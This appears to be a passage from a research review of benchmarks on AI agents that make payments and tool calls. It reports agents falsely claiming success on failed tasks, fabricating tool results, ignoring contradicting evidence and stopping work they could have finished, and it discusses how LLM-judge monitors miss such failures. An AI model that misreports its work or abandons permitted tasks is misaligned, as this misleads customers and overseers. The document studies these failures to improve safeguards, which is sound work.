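| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 0 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72 | 4 | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | 61 | 10 | 16 |
| GLM 5.3 | 60 | 19 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 12 | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 56 | 20 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 26 | 2 |

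The five best models made no money errors. The weak ones usually handled the ordinary part of the work well. Sonnet 5.5, for example, passed all 27 tasks whose main difficulty was keeping to a budget, but only 7 of the 26 built around dishonest sellers. Price is a poor guide to which group a model belongs in. Including data and model fees, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.26 per task and Sonnet 5.5 cost $0.44.

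### Paying again for the same item

When sellers asked agents to pay a second time for data they had already bought, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the requests it received, while Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine of its requests.

Chen and colleagues published the records of one task in which Opus and Sonnet behaved identically until the last purchase. Each had bought 12 items at $0.001 when a seller asked it to pay again for a filing sheet. Opus refused and bought the sheet from another seller for $0.010. Sonnet paid the first seller another $0.001 and failed the task.

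Sonnet's run cost less, at $0.013 against $0.022, and both were within the budget. A spending limit would have missed the duplicate, much as a check on the total misses a wrong split. Software has to compare individual purchases to find it. Chen and colleagues recommend two such checks before every payment: searching the buyer's receipts for the same item, and comparing the quote with the listed price. Repeat charges and above-list quotes accounted for 112 of the 141 times a seller's trap succeeded.

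Chen and colleagues did not build and measure these checks, but the receipt check looks easy to automate because the wallet already has the history. Deciding what counts as the same item is harder. Buying last quarter's filing twice is almost certainly a mistake, but buying an hourly share price twice may be intentional.

The error rates are a poor guide to ordinary commerce because the sellers in this test cheat so often. GPT-6 Astra met 127 traps in its 80 tasks. The sums were also far too small to show whether agents take more care with large ones. All three researchers work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway the test ran its models through, so the company has an interest in how people judge agents that spend money.

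### Duplicates without a dishonest seller

An honest service can cause a double payment too. If an agent sends a charge and the connection times out, the charge may or may not have gone through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in this situation, using simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar work. The table shows how often two of the models caused a duplicate when told to do everything exactly once.

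| What went wrong | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The action went through (in full or part), but the agent got a timeout or an error | 0% | 0% |
| The request was still on its way when the agent checked | 68% | 25% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 74% |

In the first case, a receipt check works because the agent finds the charge and does not send it again. In the second case, the agent checks too early, finds nothing and sends a new charge before the original arrives. In the third case, the agent sees an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

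Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the second case unless the agent knows how long a request can remain in transit. Suppose the agent finds no charge after a timeout. Either the service will never carry out the request or it has not done so yet, and the agent cannot tell which. An agent that always gets the job done must resend in the first situation, so it will also resend in the second and charge the customer twice.

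Waiting helps only when delays are short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait before checking cut duplicates to 1%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait still left duplicates in 16% of episodes.

The better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses if it resends the request. If the service has already acted on a request with that key, it returns the earlier result instead of acting again. When Li added keys to every action that lacked protection against repeats and changed nothing else, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first request or made up a new one for the retry. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, found no duplicates in 960 runs once the servers themselves filtered out repeated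 requests.

An agent can prevent a second charge without knowing whether the first one succeeded. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), three simpler methods each allowed repeated effects in 66 of 100 trials. A fourth method prevented every repeat but left the outcome uncertain in all 100 trials. Only the full method, which also reconciled the agent's record with the service's, avoided both problems.

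Keys work only if the service is honest, because a seller who wants to charge twice can ignore them. They also don't help when an agent starts a purchase over. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a $15.50 checkout correctly. The simulated customer then pressed for details that the agent did not have. The agent wrongly said its earlier result was fabricated, and later ran the whole checkout again under a new transaction number. The run passed every check on the agent's actions, arguments, order of steps and replies. A check of the final records caught the duplicate because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. A receipt check before the second checkout could have prevented it.

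### Why the pass rates differ so much

Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol were run on both main tests, so differences between the models cannot explain the gap in results. Their full-pass rates across all of Bank-World were 43%, 38% and 49%, respectively, compared with 98% or 99% on the payment tasks.

Part of the gap comes from the grading. Bank-World's grading programs apply 7 to 68 binding checks to each single-turn task, and small chances of failure add up. An agent that met each of ten independent requirements 92% of the time would meet all ten only 43% of the time. Some requirements also don't involve amounts. In the equipment-financing task, 31 of the 32 attempts lost credit for omitting one fact from a review note, whether or not they had paid the suppliers correctly. The full-pass rate is therefore much lower than the share of attempts with the right amounts.

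Strict grading is not the whole explanation. Banerjee and colleagues also require an agent to pass every check, yet the 16 systems they tested passed 64% to 84% of tasks. None of those systems was among the four in Bank-World, and the tasks were shorter, with fewer than half listing more than one required action.

The larger difference is probably in how the agent finds the right amount. In the purchasing test, the seller quotes a price and the agent can compare it with a list. The published valuation task tells the agent to multiply each closing price by the number of shares. In Bank-World, the agent has to work out from loan records, agreements and emails which numbers belong in the calculation, and many of the failures began at this step. Gemini 4 Argon made no money errors in 80 purchasing tasks, but it split the partnership's cash wrongly in all eight attempts.

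The purchasing test also ran each task only once, so it cannot show whether a model that passed would pass again. In Bank-World, which ran each task eight times, Opus passed at least once on 35 of the 50 tasks but passed all eight attempts on only 8.

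## What one wrong argument does to the result

The banking and purchasing tests counted wrong amounts that agents produced on their own. They do not measure how much damage a single wrong value does, because a run that contains one may also fail for other reasons. *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (Gurram, 2026) isolated the effect by running each task twice, once normally and once with one argument swapped for a wrong one. A later version of the paper, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, replaced much of the original analysis.

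### The same task, run twice

The tasks use simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Each pair of runs works as follows:

1. The agent carries out a request as usual, for example looking up the weather in London.
2. The same model gets the same request again, and the test software makes one swap in its first tool call, such as Manchester for London or one drug for a related one.
3. The tool runs the changed call and returns a normal response. The software leaves later calls alone, so an agent that notices the problem can repeat the lookup correctly.
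4. A validator scores both runs.

The simulated tools always return the same reply to the same call, so the validator, a rule-based program, can determine what the correct call would have returned. It checks the tools used, the arguments, the final state of the records, and whether the values in the answer match the correct reply.

Gurram ran 1,085 pairs on seven models:

| | Correct with the change | Wrong with the change | Total |
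|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the change | 230 | 286 | 516 |
| Wrong without the change | 47 | 522 | 569 |
| Total | 277 | 808 | 1,085 |

The error rate rose from 52.4% (569 of 1,085) to 74.5% (808 of 1,085). Pairs with the same outcome in both runs cancel out, so the difference depends only on the pairs that changed:

(*b* − *c*) / *n* = (286 − 47) / 1,085 = 22.0 percentage points

*b* is the number of pairs that were wrong only with the change, *c* is the number that were wrong only without it, and *n* is the total number of pairs. The 95% interval is 18.4 to 25.5 points.

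Subtracting *c* matters because a model's results can vary between identical runs. Two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, disagreed on about 15% of labels. Some of the 286 tasks would have failed on a second attempt anyway, and the 47 changes in the other direction roughly offset them. Saying that 286 of 516 correct tasks (55%) became wrong omits this correction and somewhat overstates the effect.

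In many pairs the change had little chance to do harm, because the agent made no working call. In 376 pairs, the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed the schema check. The error rate in this group rose 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%, and 186 of the 277 tasks that had been correct became wrong. This increase better indicates what happens when software accepts a wrong value, but it is not a clean causal estimate, because Gurram selected the group by what happened after the change.

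### Two models that only looked robust

| Model | Pairs | Errors without the change | Errors with it | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 175 | 53.1% | 89.1% | 36.0 |
| o3-mini | 35 | 22.9% | 57.1% | 34.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 175 | 42.3% | 75.4% | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 175 | 29.7% | 62.3% | 32.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 175 | 33.7% | 58.3% | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 175 | 66.9% | 69.7% | 2.9 |
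| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 175 | 94.9% | 95.4% | 0.6 |

The last two models rarely got far enough for the wrong value to matter, so they seem almost unaffected by it. Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs and often made up a result instead. GPT-4o-mini executed no call in 95 of its altered runs, and in 79 it wrote at least one call that failed the schema check. Across the other five models, the wrong value raised the error rate by 31.7 points.

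### How the error reaches the answer

In 157 of the 286 tasks that turned wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. The arguments it originally wrote itself were right in 152 of those 157 tasks. In 135 of the 157, the answer also contained values that the correct tool reply did not support. If the other 22 did not count as errors, the overall rise would still be about 20 points.

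In the remaining failures, the agent left 48 tasks unfinished, refused 39 and made up a tool result in 27. It gave wrong values in 9 answers despite a correct call, and 6 runs ended in schema errors. A wrong value can therefore disrupt a run without appearing in the final answer, and someone who checks only the answer could attribute the failure to a different cause.

### Why the judge panel saw so little

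Gurram also had three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, judge the final answers by majority vote. On the same 1,085 pairs, the panel judged 69.7% of answers wrong when the argument was wrong and 67.2% when it wasn't, a rise of only 2.5 points with an interval that includes zero. In the 376 pairs with clean calls, the rise was 9.6 points. For DeepSeek-V3, the panel got the direction wrong, finding an error rate 6.3 points lower when the argument was wrong.

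The judges compared each answer with a reference text that described the task but did not contain the correct result. If the reference describes a report on London's weather and the agent answers 14 degrees, a judge cannot tell from the two texts whether that is the temperature in London or in Manchester. When the altered call ran without an error, only 22.1% of answers included the substituted value, such as the wrong city or patient, which could have exposed the mistake.

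The panel also failed most answers whether or not the argument was wrong. In the clean-call group, it failed 80.1% of the unaltered runs, while the validator failed 26.3%. An answer that the panel already fails cannot add to the rise.

These figures imply rough values for the panel's detection rate *D* and false alarm rate *F*. If both rates are the same with and without the change, the rise the panel measures is the true rise multiplied by *D* − *F*. If the validator's 22.0 points is the true rise, *D* − *F* is 2.5 / 22.0, or about 0.11. The panel's overall error rates then imply that it flagged about 73% of wrong runs and 61% of correct ones. The reversed result for DeepSeek-V3 suggests that the rates varied between models, so these percentages are only averages.

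Matching keywords between the answer and the reference did even worse. The error rate it measured fell by 3.2 points when the argument was wrong, because an answer about the wrong city still shares words with the reference.

Judges that check individual arguments also depend heavily on what their input contains. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed a correct value among several wrong ones in an earlier tool result. When the correct value was visible, four judges scored right values above wrong ones in 92% to nearly 100% of comparisons. When the part of the result containing it was cut from their input, they did so in only 40% to 49%, slightly worse than guessing, so they tended to favour a visible wrong value over the missing correct one.

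Ma and colleagues then had a separate model read the full history, without seeing the agent's value, and write down what the value should be. With that text, all four judges ranked right values above wrong ones at least 98% of the time. Hiding the agent's value from the separate model is important. When the judges instead got snippets chosen because they contained that value, three of the four accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong arguments. A larger judge is not a reliable substitute for this kind of evidence. In *AgentJudgeBench*, accuracy on hard queries without a known answer levelled off at 77% to 82% regardless of model size.

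### What the human annotators saw

Three people labelled 100 of the answers and agreed closely with one another. Their majority label differed from the validator's in 18 cases. An adjudicator who had the correct tool replies reviewed those cases and did not side with the annotators in any of them.

The annotators worked from the same descriptive references as the judges. They could check whether an answer was a plausible response to the request, but not whether its values came from the right patient or city. Their close agreement shows that they read the same incomplete information in the same way. People who approve an agent's work from its final message alone have a similar limitation.

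The adjudication was also not fully independent, because the adjudicator relied on the same correct replies as the validator. The result therefore mainly confirms that the validator applied its standard properly. Gurram also developed some of the validator's rules while inspecting part of the same data. The answer key itself needed checking, because the stored solution contradicted the request in 38% of the tasks that the validator could score.

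### A monitor that mostly declined to answer

Gurram tested a monitor that withholds the answer when a second tool or schema error occurs in a run, or when the answer contains a number that appears in no tool reply. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the share of tasks with a wrong answer, as scored by keyword matching, fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

Most of that improvement came from answering less often. The monitor withheld 33.5% of answers, and withholding the same number at random would have reduced wrong answers to 0.665 × 55.8% = 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing the right answers to withhold. The rule about repeated errors was usually right, since 85% of the tasks it stopped were ones the agent got wrong without the monitor. The rule about unsupported numbers was right only 24% of the time, partly because list numbering and parts of dates triggered it.

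The monitor looks even worse by the validator's scores. On the 475 tasks the validator could score, the agent was correct on 144 without the monitor and on 41 with it. The monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks. Without the monitor, the agent had got 100 of these wrong, but choosing 186 tasks at random would have included about 130 wrong answers. Random variation between runs accounts for part of this.

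The monitor also did not help against a wrong argument that the schema accepts. Its error rule stopped 3.2% of 374 runs with such an argument and 3.5% of the same tasks without one. Gurram suggests comparing the arguments that actually ran with the names and dates in the request. The paper does not fairly measure how well that works, because the test replaced exactly the values that such a check looks for.

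### Withdrawn results and an unusual setup

The first version of the paper reported that an injected error led to a wrong answer with a probability of about 0.62, and that a model's ability to reject bad values was unrelated to its ability to recover from them. Gurram withdrew both claims after reading the scoring code. The score for one stage of a run depended on whether keyword matching had marked the answer wrong, so it could not show whether that stage caused the wrong answer. The "rejection" score mostly measured whether the agent had made a tool call. By that measure, Gemini-2.0-Flash had rejected 95% of the bad values.

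The paired comparison avoids these problems, but the size of the difference it measures still depends on the agent software. The software did not show models the tool schemas, which caused many malformed calls. When Gurram supplied the schemas, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on unaltered tasks rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The software also accepted a final answer written in the same message as a tool call and ended the run before making the call, which accounts for most of the made-up results. A better setup could either reduce or increase the measured harm, because an agent that makes more valid calls has more chances to execute one with a wrong value.

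The seven models are old, the tools are simulated, and the test changed only the first call. The change came after the agent had chosen the right value, so an agent that reread its own call would see London and find nothing wrong. If the agent had written Manchester by mistake, it could find the error by rereading the call. The test by Xiong and colleagues is closer to this second case, because the faulty call was in the agent's own history. Across their nine models, a wrong value reduced task completion by 2.4 to 23.3 points. These smaller losses do not show that a visible mistake is easier to correct, because the tasks and scoring also differed.

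In ordinary use, some calls change after the agent writes them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, replayed commands from the work of software developers on Windows. One of the tools in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. In a separate test, 13 models each wrote a correct command to save a file change with a message containing quotation marks. The software that passed on the command mishandled the quotation marks, and only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent reported success when the task had failed. In all these cases, a log of what the agent wrote would look correct, so a checker needs to see what the receiving program got.

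### Newer models and wrong tool replies

When an agent makes a call with a wrong argument, it receives a normal reply about the wrong thing. Several newer tests alter the reply instead of the argument. They measure whether the agent notices the altered reply, but not how often a wrong argument would produce such a reply.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek models on simulated airline and shop tasks that each model had already solved without a fault.

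| False information in the reply | Runs in which the agent relied on it |
|---|---|
| A return flight dated before the outbound one | 149 of 149 |
| The wrong type of payment method | 89 of 150 |
| The wrong option for an ordered item | 47 of 58 |
| "Success" for an update that never happened | 101 of 141 |

In the first case, the outbound date was in the same reply, so the agents could have spotted the contradiction without another lookup. In the case of the false success message, agents that reread the reservation first relied on the message in 17 of 57 runs, while agents that didn't reread it relied on the message in all 84. This comparison alone does not prove that rereading helped, because more careful agents may both reread and avoid errors. But when He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to reread, reliance on the message rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115.

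A schema check flagged none of the 120 runs that people also reviewed. An LLM judge with the full trajectory found 56% of the runs in which the agent relied on the false information. When told what would contradict that information, the judge found 83%, but it also flagged 16 of the 20 runs that contained a fault the agent had not relied on. Such a judge may detect a fault without establishing whether the agent acted on it.

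Agents notice some wrong values, but less often than they notice error messages. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents treated the reply as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% of runs where the call succeeded normally. Telling the agents to check every result made no measurable difference, and reasoning models noticed fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts.

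In Kraishan's test, a wrong value had little effect on the final records. After a wrong value, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a clean run, while two clean runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. This does not contradict Gurram's result. Kraishan changed only what the agent read, and many such values change what the agent tells the user but not the records. Gurram changed the call itself and checked the answer as well as the records.

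Performance can fall much further when replies lose information. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which succeeded on 97.9% of clean tasks and 45.5% of tasks with a disturbed reply. The 45.5% figure covers more than wrong values, since some replies had lost necessary information that even a person could not always recover.

In some settings, agents often recover from an error. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* describes 3,175 question-answering runs in which one important tool output was replaced and later calls worked normally. Of the runs that were judged, 87.5% still reached the correct answer, mostly without the agent mentioning the problem. Recovery is probably easier with factual questions, because the agent can search again or may already know the answer, whereas it cannot know a patient's appointment date in advance.

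Agents also see evidence that contradicts an error and continue anyway. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through long runs and found that evidence against the error had appeared before any symptom in 68 runs (72%). The agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs they never mentioned the evidence, and in 19 they acknowledged it but continued unchanged. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents replanned, retried or otherwise responded to a problem in 34 runs, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief.

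## Customer-service agents that report success when the record is wrong

An agent that has used a wrong value or skipped a step may still tell the customer that a refund is on its way. The customer will probably not complain until the money fails to arrive. Much of the evidence on how often agents make such false reports comes from one public test, τ²-bench, and the recorded runs on its leaderboard.

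### How τ²-bench works

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates three customer-service desks. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions about what the customer wants. The agent gets the company's policy and tools for looking up and changing records, and talks to the customer. When the conversation ends, a program checks the final state of the records.

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
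|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 115 | 114 |
| Agent's tools for looking up records | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Agent's tools for changing records | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Customer's own tools | none | none | 30 |
| Main check at the end | Do the records match the answer key? | Do the records match the answer key? | Does the phone service work? |

In the telecom tasks, part of the problem is often on the customer's simulated phone. If airplane mode is on, only the customer can turn it off, so the agent has to explain how.

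Some recorded failures are not the agent's fault. Reviewers found that the simulated customer made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. The answer keys have faults too. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known problems with 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, which τ²-bench inherited. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the customer wanted to use the gift card with the smallest balance, but the answer key named another card, so an agent that chose the right card would have failed. Sierra, the company behind τ²-bench, corrected many such tasks in the next version, according to its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement.

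The tasks at the three desks are now easy for the best models. Sierra reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of them, and Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* entry lists the test as saturated. A newer set of banking tasks was much harder. When it came out in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed only 25.5% on the first try.

### Missing actions and wrong arguments

A failed state check does not show what went wrong. In *LedgerAgent*, Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) sorted the failed runs of three models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5, by cause. The runs came from the three τ²-bench desks and 20 telehealth tasks from a related test. In 70.3% of the failures the agent had left out a required action, and in 20.4% it had called the right tool with a wrong argument. Unauthorised actions, policy violations and other faults made up the remaining 9.3%.

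In many of the omissions, the agent looked up the right records, met a complication such as a limit on payment methods, and then stopped or passed the customer to a person when it could have continued within the rules. Agents in Bank-World also often left work unfinished.

Multiplying the wrong-argument shares by the average failure rates gives a rough estimate of how often a run failed for this reason.

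| Desk | Runs that failed | Failures due to a wrong argument | Implied share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 29% | 33.9% | 10% |
| Retail | 35% | 20.0% | 7% |
| Telecom | 24% | at most 1.3% | under 1% |
| Telehealth | 73% | 25.9% | 19% |

The telehealth tools require many values, including a provider number, an appointment type and whether to bill the insurer. Telecom has fewer values to get wrong, because actions such as switching off airplane mode need none. An agent that enters a wrong value in telecom can also still pass the check if the phone works at the end.

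Each failed run has only one category in this analysis. A run with both a missing action and a wrong argument is counted under only one of these, so the true share of failed runs with a wrong argument may be higher than reported.

*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) also found that models have more trouble with the values in a tool call than with its format. A small Gemini model read the tool descriptions of seven Model Context Protocol servers and wrote test scenarios, each with a request and the calls that should fulfil it. A larger Gemini model scored the results, giving full marks for the choice of tools in 77% of 391 records but for the arguments in only 42%. Inaccurate values were the most common argument fault, affecting 223 records, compared with 31 for wrong types and 11 for wrong argument names.

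These are faults in test scenarios that a model wrote, not in the runs of an agent doing a job. The scoring model also had no answer key, although a judge from another company found the same pattern. Git, a version-control program whose tools take 11.2 arguments on average, had the lowest argument scores. Seven of those tools take an argument called "ref", whose meaning varies from tool to tool.

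### LedgerAgent's record of the facts

Uddin and colleagues sorted those failures to see what still went wrong after they added two safeguards to the agents. The first is a ledger, a structured copy of everything the agent has looked up. Ordinary code, not a model, stores each successful lookup under a fixed label such as "orders.1234". The agent sees the whole ledger before every turn, so it doesn't have to search a long conversation for an order number. The ledger shows a change to a record only after the agent looks that record up again.

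The other safeguard is a gate that checks every call that would change a record. It applies 10 rules in the airline domain, 12 in retail, 6 in telecom and none in telehealth. If a call breaks a rule, the gate blocks it and the agent gets an explanation.

In one retail task, a customer who had paid for a $989.70 tablet with a gift card wanted to return it and have the refund go to a Mastercard. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the account, but the agent proposed the Mastercard. The card number was valid and belonged to the customer, so a schema check or a simple ownership check would have accepted it. The gate compared it with the order's payment history and blocked the call. The agent then explained the rule, the customer agreed to the gift card, and the refund went through.

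This shows that the gate can stop a wrong argument, but not how often it did so. Uddin and colleagues sorted only the failures of agents that had the ledger, so there is no rate for agents without it to compare with the 20.4%. The single-attempt pass rates are indirect evidence.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.0% → 74.0% | 57.5% → 70.6% | 90.8% → 76.5% | 15.0% → 25.0% |
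| GLM-5 | 66.5% → 76.0% | 61.0% → 67.1% | 80.3% → 75.9% | 20.0% → 27.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 61.5% → 63.0% | 33.6% → 58.1% | 81.8% → 74.8% | 18.8% → 28.8% |

MiniMax's retail failures fell from 66.4% to 41.9% of runs. Better arguments probably account for some of that drop, but the agent may also have skipped fewer steps because it could easily see the facts. The telehealth gains must have come from the ledger, since the gate had no rules there, but they were measured on only 20 tasks.

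Telecom results got worse for all three models on this measure, although GLM-5 and MiniMax solved more tasks in all four attempts. Pass rates may have fallen partly because the customer can change the phone's settings after the agent has checked them. The ledger then shows an outdated value more prominently than before.

### Failures that end with a claim of success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined what agents told the customer when they failed. The study covers 9,876 runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, from the τ²-bench leaderboard. In each of the 1,730 failed runs, Advani searched the agent's last message for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully", and for phrases that admit failure or offer a transfer to a person. Advani counted a run as a false success if the message contained a phrase of the first kind and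 none of the second.

| Desk | Runs | Failures | Failures with a claim of success | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| Total | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

A person who reviewed 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. The models differed widely, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The latter is a reasoning model, and it often inferred that the action had worked instead of checking the record.

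These figures cover every cause of a wrong record, including wrong arguments, skipped steps, changes that the policy forbids and calls that the agent never made. The shares from LedgerAgent cannot be used to split the 616 false successes by cause, because the models were different and an agent that skips a step may describe its work differently from one that enters a wrong value.

The label can also apply when the agent accurately described what it did. If the agent in the tablet case had refunded the Mastercard and said so, its statement would have been true, but the run would have counted as a false success because the refund broke the shop's rules. In some cases, the agent may also have done the work correctly and reported it accurately, but a faulty answer key rejected it.

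A second dataset, from AppWorld, does not rely on phrases because the agent writes "success" or "fail" in a database field when it finishes. AppWorld tests agents in simulated shopping, payment and music apps. Advani kept only the agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail". These agents wrote "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%). The models were older, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so this high rate is weak evidence about current agents.

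### Judges against word statistics

Advani next tested whether a monitor could distinguish false successes from real ones, and measured its performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

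Five LLM judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, read a sample of runs under several sets of instructions. The highest score, 0.640, came from Sonnet when it was not shown the agent's last message. Sonnet scored 0.632 when given the task's full specification, including the expected actions.

A much simpler detector scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. It counts words and pairs of words in a run and learns which are more common in false successes. Its most useful clues included "has been" and "successfully". It does not check the record, and it depends on the vocabulary of the type of business it was trained on. When Advani trained the detector on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, it scored 0.67 on average, and a simpler version scored 0.70.

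Advani's explanation is that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent finished. On a failure scale from 0 to 1, three judges scored runs with confident wording 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs in which the agent admitted failure. Part of that gap is reasonable, because an agent that says it failed is usually right.

Removing the closing message is a better test of the explanation. It raised AUROC for four of the five judges, but by less than 0.08, and lowered it for DeepSeek-R1. Confident endings therefore seem to account for only a small part of the problem. The judges may also have lacked the relevant records. Advani cut each tool result to 300 characters in the text prepared for the detectors. If the judges received the same text, they could not have seen most of a long order. Ma and colleagues found that judges did much worse when the text they were given did not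 contain the correct value.

The comparison also favours the detector because Advani selected the false successes by their confident wording, and the detector could learn to flag such wording. Masking its 30 most important terms made almost no difference, but many related words remained. In another test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last message of 50 honest failures as a confident claim of success. This made them false successes, but the detector flagged only 10.

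The other advantage is in the results for human review. If people check the most suspicious 10% of runs, the detector finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But the two apparently faced very different samples. The share of false successes in a sample equals the share of runs flagged, times the share of flags that are right, divided by the share of false successes found:

- Detector: 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72 = 7%
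- Judge: 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13 = 45%

In a sample where 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes, so the judge's 13% is less poor than it looks. The gap in AUROC between 0.64 and 0.83 remains, because AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are. The judges are also no longer current, and Advani's results do not show how a 2026 model with full access to the records would do.

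### Why telecom agents rarely claimed false success

In telecom, only 15 of 442 failures ended with the agent claiming it had completed the task. Advani suggests this may be because the customer can check the phone, but warns that one service desk is too little evidence. The explanation is plausible because an airline customer in τ²-bench has no tools and knows only what the agent says, whereas a telecom customer whose data connection is still down can object before the conversation ends.

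Differences in wording could also explain part of the gap between the telecom and airline figures, but are unlikely to explain all of it. Advani searched for phrases that suit refunds, bookings and cancellations, and a message such as "Your mobile data is working again" would not match any of them. But Advani could not classify the last message in 18% of telecom failures, and even if all of those were false claims, the total would be 21%, less than half the airline figure.

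A stronger objection is that telecom agents fail in a different way. In 79% of their failures, they admitted a problem or offered a transfer in their last message. In the LedgerAgent analysis, almost all telecom failures were missing actions, and an agent that gives up halfway has little success to report. The state checks also differ. A wrong value doesn't count as a failure in telecom if the phone still works, but a similar error in airline or retail could fail the run and produce a false success.

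Barres and colleagues came close to testing the idea when they repeated the telecom tasks without a customer and gave the agent the customer's tools. GPT-4.1's success rate rose by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25. Sharing control with a customer therefore made the tasks harder, but it could still have made false claims rarer. Comparing the agents' final reports with and without a customer would show whether it did, but Barres and colleagues compared only success rates.

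### Safeguarding the steps that change a record

Cuadron and colleagues, at Amazon, concentrated on state-changing steps, which make up only 14% to 18% of a run. Most steps are lookups. They compared the number of steps of each type in a run with the number in a correct run. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing step cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. If a run had an 80% chance of success, one extra or missing state-changing step would reduce it to about 14%, and one extra or missing lookup would reduce it to about 76%.

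Across the three models tested, a difference of one state-changing step cut the odds of success by 87% to 96% on airline tasks and by 55% to 92% on retail tasks. The drop is less surprising given that the test grades the final records, and an extra change usually makes them wrong. The method also counts steps but ignores their values, so a refund to the wrong card counts the same as a refund to the right one.

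SABER, the safeguard that Cuadron and colleagues built, works as follows:

1. A helper model checks whether the agent's next call would change a record.
2. If so, the helper describes the call in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it.
3. The helper also reminds the agent of the rules that matter most.
4. It summarises older parts of the conversation and shows the agent only the relevant ones.

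The table shows the share of tasks passed without and with SABER, on a version of the tasks that Cuadron and colleagues had corrected.

| Model | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% → 78.2% | 66.9% → 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% → 82.0% | 81.4% → 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% → 80.3% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

The weakest model gained the most. The smaller differences could be chance, because there are only 50 airline tasks and each figure is an average of three runs. GPT-5's gain of 3.1 points is one or two tasks per run.

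Cuadron and colleagues also tested the reminder and confirmation separately with Qwen3-Thinking, keeping the summaries throughout. On airline tasks, the pass rate rose from 58.0% to 68.0% with the reminder alone, 68.7% with confirmation alone, and 78.7% with both. On retail tasks, either one alone brought the pass rate above 80%, but both together reached only 77.7%. These pass rates are for whole tasks, so they do not measure how many wrong arguments the customer caught.

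Claude Sonnet 4 played the customer who confirmed each step. It was given the customer's instructions and did not get tired or impatient, as a real customer might. After the customer replies, the agent's next action runs without another check, so a new mistake in a corrected call could go through. SABER also does not check lookups, although Gurram's experiment showed that a wrong value in a lookup can make the answer wrong.

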